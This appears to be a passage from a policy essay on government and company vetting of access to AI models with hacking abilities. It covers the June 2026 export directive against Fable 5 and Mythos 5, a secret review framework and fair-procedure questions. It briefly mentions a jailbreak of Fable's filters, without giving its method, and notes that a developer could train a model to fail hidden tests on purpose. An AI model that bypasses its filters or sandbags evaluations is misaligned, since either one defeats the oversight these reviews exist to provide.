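Each part of the approval process still has to pass the proportionality test separately. Daybreak's rule that individuals must use a physical security key passes easily. A medical report like the one for gun applicants would fail the suitability step.

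A condition can also stop being suitable. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones at hacking within months, so requiring approval for access to a given level of ability soon protects less. Once anyone can download an equivalent model, a provider should need a new reason to keep vetting people for the closed one. Daybreak already partly reflects this, since its lower tier mostly lifts refusals on older models.

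### The June 2026 directive

The US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by nationality. Anthropic had released both on June 9, Fable to the public and Mythos to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's filters (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, which he did the same day.

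On Friday, June 12, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10pm, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

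The stated reason was foreign espionage. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Officials talked about the jailbreak separately.

Americans lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Checking the nationality of people who log in wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that foreign employees can also reach a model indirectly, through internal tools, automated workflows and agents that call it.

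Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

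### Whether Commerce had the power

The letter relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. Commerce can impose this requirement through a private letter to one company, without consulting the public. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that nobody had used such grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

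It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the government lacked this power.

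Commerce could reply that access does leak the technology, because users can train another model on a system's outputs, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

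The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was more open to the government's position. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggested that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That theory might justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The lawsuit therefore didn't settle the question. An American court would have asked whether Commerce had the authority to issue the directive and perhaps whether the directive violated free speech. It wouldn't have applied the European test, but the test's four steps are still a useful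 way to judge the policy.

### Testing the directive

**Aim.** Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from hostile intelligence services is legitimate. Critics suspected another motive, because the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August, a judge called the Pentagon's measures in that dispute illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

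There is also evidence of a real security concern. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency had pressed for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, of ties to China. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and a grudge against Anthropic would not easily explain that request. The government's motives may have been mixed, but the directive probably passes this step.

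**Suitability.** The directive did little for its stated aim. Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, so the new rule mainly shut out allies and foreigners living in the United States, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that people can easily fake their location, and that the directive didn't stop Americans from passing the model's answers to foreigners. Switching the models off for everyone closed these gaps, but this was a side effect of Anthropic being unable to apply the rule.

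The jailbreak also gave users little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but two outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts were designed for defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

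The government could still argue that a limited way around the filters might lead to a broader one. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic itself had warned that the model's full abilities were too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to worry about any bypass. The directive narrowly passes this test, because a measure has to help only a little.

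**Necessity.** The directive fails here, because several milder options were available:

- Commerce could have limited the order to users linked to China, Russia and the other countries of concern, which are the ones that its military-intelligence rule names.
- It could have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.
- It could have left Mythos 5 with its trusted partners. A way round Fable's filters was no reason to take away a version that had fewer filters in the first place.
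- Anthropic could have sent every request about security to Opus 4.8, Fable's usual substitute, until it had a better filter.

Commerce adopted the second and much of the third of these on June 26, which suggests they had been possible all along. The eventual fix was also mild. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

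Officials called the controls a last resort. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a security threat. Even on Sacks's account, 90 minutes was very little time to look for a milder measure.

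The same department wrote a much narrower rule in November, about remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Coverage depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, which a supplier can look up. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce wasn't facing an emergency when it wrote that rule, but the comparison shows that a restriction can be targeted much more precisely at the people it is meant for.

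**Balance.** In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer cites no evidence of actual espionage but still finds the government's case persuasive, because officials who fear a leak can stop it first and argue about the technical details later. That reasoning is fair for the first day or two, because a leaked capability is hard to recall and officials can always restore access to a model.

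But hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product overnight, including some who were using it to defend computer networks. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Critics of the order feared that AI companies would now remove abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and hackers kept theirs. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while cutting off Britain (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

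Alexy's formula shows how much depends on the evidence. Suppose the loss to users was certain (1) but moderate (2), because they still had Opus 4.8, and protecting networks from foreign spies was of serious importance (4). If the danger from the jailbreak was plausible on June 12 (½), W = (4 × ½) / (2 × 1) = 1, and the government could reasonably have decided either way. Once tests showed that weaker models could do the same things, the evidence of a special danger deserved no more than ¼, which made W at most ½.

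A pause of a few days might have been defensible at this step if nothing milder had been available, but nearly three weeks was much harder to justify. The terms on which Commerce lifted the controls are easier to defend, because reporting attacks and testing safeguards burden Anthropic more than its users. The exception is the warning that the restrictions could return if "circumstances change", because a hospital that relies on Fable cannot know what would make it unavailable again.

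## Who decides, and what an applicant is owed

Even a proportionate condition can be applied badly. A reviewer might confuse two people with the same name, favour a friend's company or leave an application unread for months. Who the reviewer works for affects how likely such failures are, and they matter less when the applicant can do something about them.

### Companies, governments and independent bodies

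| | AI company | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and sees how customers use it | Has criminal records and intelligence on foreign spies | Can hire experts, but needs information from the other two |
| Speed | Minutes to weeks | Fast in an emergency, often slow otherwise | Slow until it has staff and routines |
| Accountability | To its owners, and to customers through contracts | To voters and courts, if they can see what it does | Depends on who appoints it and what it must publish |
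| Conflicts of interest | Sales, and competition with applicants | Politics, trade disputes and spying | Its funders, and experts with ties to the industry |

An AI company would struggle to find out whether an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. For example, Anthropic could hardly have checked on its own whether the South Korean telecoms firm with access to Mythos had ties to China. But Anthropic, unlike US officials, could see what the firm was asking Mythos to do.

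Anthropic and the US government both have conflicts of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which may compete with the security firms that apply to use Mythos, so it could gain by rejecting a strong rival. For the government, the conflict is the one Leicht described. A model that helps everyone repair their software may close holes that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to spy.

Independent bodies already control access to some sensitive resources. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on about half a million volunteers, decides which researchers may use it. A similar body for AI would not share a company's interest in selling its model or a government's interest in protecting its spies. But it would need a large staff to check a million applicants, and it would depend on the AI companies to enforce its decisions.

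A company could decide ordinary applications, the government could warn it about particular threats, and an independent body could hear appeals. In the earlier example, the check rejected about 20,000 of a million applicants, so the independent body would review at most 2% of the cases, and those are the ones where a second opinion is most useful.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US government took a much larger role in 2026, although it described that role as voluntary. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

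The agencies also had to design a framework through which a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to use the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to these partners, though news reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have a model before the public gets it.

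The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. That clause is standard in executive orders, but it matters more than usual when the order leads to a list of favoured companies.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. These are good reasons to let defenders use a dangerous model first. The order also tells officials to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to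 get for defenders who need help, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government wanted to keep advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states. The framework didn't exist yet, so OpenAI and the government had to improvise.

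Sam Altman and OpenAI described the arrangement differently. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). In its milder public statement, OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to Roytburg and Nolan, the company described sending names to officials, who gave feedback. If officials could block a name, Altman's description is more accurate.

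OpenAI's own rules wouldn't have required this. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but didn't produce a working one, so the company rated it below the Critical level. The government may have had good reasons to be stricter, but it didn't publish a standard that Sol had failed.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the "long-term default". It called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wide release, and wanted a process it could repeat for later models. The company loses sales while access to a model is limited, but its request for a predictable process would be reasonable even without that commercial interest. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, and Sol went on general release the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

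### The trusted partner list

The government seems to have gained influence over the companies' existing programmes too. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July CNBC report that Anthropic's Glasswing partners and OpenAI's Daybreak partners now needed government approval. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, and the White House answered that participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true if companies can stay out of the arrangement but officials choose the users for any company that joins.

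Companies badly wanted to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called trusted partner status possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies wanted the early access it brought. If a bank's supplier can scan its software with the best model two weeks before attackers get anything similar, it can repair flaws that a rival supplier won't know about.

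### The framework nobody published

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On August 4, officials went through the framework with staff from firms including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said they didn't plan to publish it.

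Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access. Various officials would carry out the review, so a developer with a complaint might not know which office to send it to.

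The framework reportedly leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the same. The exemption may make little difference for Moonshot or DeepSeek, since a voluntary American review was never likely to bind them. But an American open-weight model that reached the same level would also escape the review, and nobody could recall it once it was released. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on August 5 that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

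More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September to ask for the AI review framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). CBS News found it still unpublished on September 10. It had not been published by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were unsettled, such as which models the framework covers and who may read it.

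Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the need to keep revising the document. National security is a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to fail them on purpose, but it doesn't explain why a hospital can't know how to apply. The Daily Signal reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction, saying there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The need for revisions doesn't justify secrecy either, because governments routinely amend published rules.

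### Whether this is licensing without a statute

Developers face no penalty for ignoring the framework, so it isn't formally a licence. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable and Mythos. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that this implicitly threatened every other developer and led to OpenAI's "voluntary" preview two weeks later.

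Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the framework a "de facto licensing regime", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already argued in June, before the framework existed, that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, apparently including the administration. The secrecy since then has left that problem largely unresolved.

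This argument's weak point is that no developer is known to have openly refused, so nobody has seen what would happen if one did. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, because an attack carried out with Sol would have been terrible for its business. A company that wants government contracts also has commercial reasons to help. Still, a company would find it hard to treat a request as optional when it comes from an official who has just taken a competitor's product off the market.

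Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Calling the system voluntary avoids that problem but leaves a judge very little to review. A customer left off the list has no refusal letter to challenge, and a developer that agreed to the terms would find it hard to sue over them.

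American courts do sometimes examine whether compliance with an official request was really voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The state described this as advice, but the Supreme Court found that it was informal censorship. A court might not see limits on a hacking tool in the same way, since the commission was trying to suppress books, but the case makes it harder for officials to avoid review by phrasing demands as requests.

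### What a fair procedure needs

Suppose a three-person security firm in Ohio has won a contract to test a water company's network, starting in four weeks. The firm applies for access to a model that writes working attacks. The reviewer confuses one of the firm's directors with a convicted fraudster and rejects the application.

If the reviewer had published the criteria, the firm could have sent proof of each director's identity from the start. Without reasons for the refusal, it might spend the next month collecting client references, which were not the problem. The firm also needs a deadline for the reviewer's decision, because an approval after five weeks would come too late for the contract. It should be able to appeal to somebody else, since the same reviewer could easily repeat the mistake.

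Once the firm is approved, its access should come up for renewal on a known date, because it might change owners or start doing different work. A known date lets the firm prepare, and the renewal gives the reviewer a chance to notice any change. The reviewer now holds three passports and a contract describing a water company's defences. It should use these documents only for vetting, keep them away from its sales staff, and delete them when it no longer needs them.

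Telling applicants why they were refused can help criminals improve their next application. Reviewers can limit this risk by naming the criterion an applicant failed without explaining how they found out. The US government resisted doing even this for its No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon ruled that the government had to give listed travellers notice and a real chance to respond. The government then began answering Americans who asked whether they were on the list, and it gave some of those listed an unclassified summary of the reasons. If the government can do this for suspected terrorists, reviewers should be able to do it for a security firm that applies for access to an AI system.

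These protections cost money. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to weigh what a person stands to lose, how many mistakes an extra safeguard would prevent, and what it would cost the government. The earlier example of a million applicants can give a rough idea for appeals:

- The check rejected 20,088 people, of whom 90 were malicious. If they all appealed and each appeal cost $200 to review, the total would be about $4 million.
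- Appeals let in nine more malicious users. If each did $100,000 of damage, that would add $900,000.
- About 19,000 legitimate applicants would get access, at a cost of roughly $260 each.

That is a bargain for a working security firm. But if each malicious user did $10 million of damage, the cost would be nearly $5,000 per legitimate applicant. Appeals over access to the most dangerous models would still be worth having, but they would need more careful reviewers.

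### How the existing schemes compare

| An applicant needs | US trusted partner list | Company programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None published | Anthropic lists the evidence it wants. OpenAI publishes who may apply, but keeps more discretion |
| Reasons for refusal | No published duty to give them | Left to the company |
| A deadline | Up to 30 days for reviewing a model, but none published for applicants | Anthropic aims for two days or two weeks in its lower tiers, and has no target for the highest |
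| Appeal | None published, and the order creates no enforceable rights | Anthropic accepts a new application after seven days |
| Renewal | No published term | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion |
| Limits on data | The order mentions confidentiality for developers but not for applicants | Anthropic normally keeps data from use for 30 days, with some exemptions |

The trusted partner list does worst. The unpublished framework might contain some of these protections, but applicants can't use protections they can't read. Anthropic's programme does best on criteria and deadlines, but a new application isn't an appeal, because the same company decides again and may judge the same evidence the same way.

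The comparison also holds only if the company makes the decision. If CNBC's sources are right, an applicant could meet every item on Anthropic's list and still be refused because an official objected. Anthropic might not know why the official objected. Under a fair procedure, the applicant would at least learn that the government had objected, and so know whom to ask.

### Small developers, foreign users and allies

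Secret rules favour the companies that have read them. A large developer that commented on the draft can plan a launch around the review, while a small one has to guess whether its next model is covered. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies that weren't briefed won't volunteer for review because they know too little about it. The government would then review fewer models, which would defeat its own purpose.

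The exemption for open models could help or hurt smaller companies. They avoid a possible 30-day delay, which helps them catch up. But Nolan reports that some people argue customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. If a bank's lawyers start asking suppliers for "reviewed" models, a developer that can't get a review will lose the sale even if its model is safer. The government could fix this by letting any developer ask for a review and making clear that a review isn't an endorsement.

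Foreign users are in an even weaker position. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and in October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the EU has no pre-release check of its own. A hospital in Lyon therefore depends on a review that its own government can't read, conducted by officials in Washington whom French voters can't remove.

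The US government owes its citizens more than it owes a French hospital, and some foreign applicants work for hostile states. But flaws in widely used software affect both countries, and a hospital in Lyon may run the same systems as one in Ohio. Excluding allies also gives them a reason to build their own models or buy Chinese ones, which wouldn't come with American conditions. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects the American rules directly to other countries' debates about AI sovereignty, meaning how far they can rely on systems that someone else controls.

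### Romania's typewriter permits

A permit for a writing tool can become a way to control what people write. In 1983, Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist government in Romania issued Decree 98, which required typewriter owners to get permission from the police. Owners had to supply a sample of the machine's type so that the police could trace an anonymous leaflet to a particular typewriter. The police could refuse people with criminal records and anyone they considered a danger to public order or state security.

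On paper, the typewriter controls look uncomfortably like a modern vetting programme, with an identity check, a background check and a record that links misuse to a person. The main differences are that a typewriter can't be used to hack a hospital's computers, and that the harm the government feared was criticism. The police could also interpret "a danger to state security" however they wanted, and nobody independent would correct them.

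Chatbots resemble typewriters more than hacking tools do, because people use them to write speeches, leaflets and letters to newspapers. A provider's logs can also reveal far more about a writer than a sample of type can. A government that decided who could use an ordinary chatbot would have more power over writers than Ceaușescu's police had.

By this standard, the Sol preview was more worrying than Daybreak's higher tiers. Daybreak restricts particular abilities and leaves the rest of the model open, whereas the preview kept almost everyone from using Sol at all, even to write a campaign speech. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner shortly before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but 13 days is a long time at the end of a campaign, and voters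 shouldn't have to trust officials not to try it.

The best defence of the June 2026 preview is that it was short, covered only new models, and took away nothing people were already using. The comparison with Romania is therefore rather unfair to it. The comparison is a better argument against making the arrangement permanent, since a future government would inherit both the list and the discretion to change it.

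### Limiting the gatekeepers

A duty of non-discrimination would address favouritism directly by requiring a company to offer a model on the same published conditions to everyone who meets them, and to refuse only for a listed reason. Anthropic, for example, could turn away a rival security firm for failing the vetting, but not for being a rival. The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 put a similar duty on railways. It forbade them to give some customers an unreasonable advantage over others, because a farmer with only one line nearby had no other way to get crops to market.

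The duty would need exceptions. A rival might want access to a model so it can train its own on the outputs (distillation), a risk railways don't face when they carry wheat. Computing power is also limited, so a company may have to make some qualified customers wait. It could serve them in order of application, or give hospitals priority under a published rule. Companies would also argue, with some justification, that being forced to serve people they distrust makes them responsible for harm they wanted to avoid. A right to refuse on specific evidence of danger should deal with most of that objection.

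A non-discrimination rule wouldn't stop the government from choosing favourites unless it bound the government too, which Congress could ensure by passing a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of the most powerful models in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has argued that this work belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These proposals would address the complaint that the current system lacks a statute, but they won't satisfy people like Thierer, who object to licensing as well as secrecy.

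A company could add its access procedure to its safety framework without waiting for Congress, though OpenAI hasn't done so in its Preparedness Framework. For each restricted ability, the company would set out who may apply, what evidence they need, how long a decision takes and who hears appeals. It could also promise to publish how many applicants it rejects and how often the government objects to an applicant.

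California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for those that don't. The state might therefore be able to enforce an access procedure in that framework, though no court has tested this. The company could still weaken the procedure, but it would have to publish and explain a significant change within 30 days, so applicants would at least know about it.
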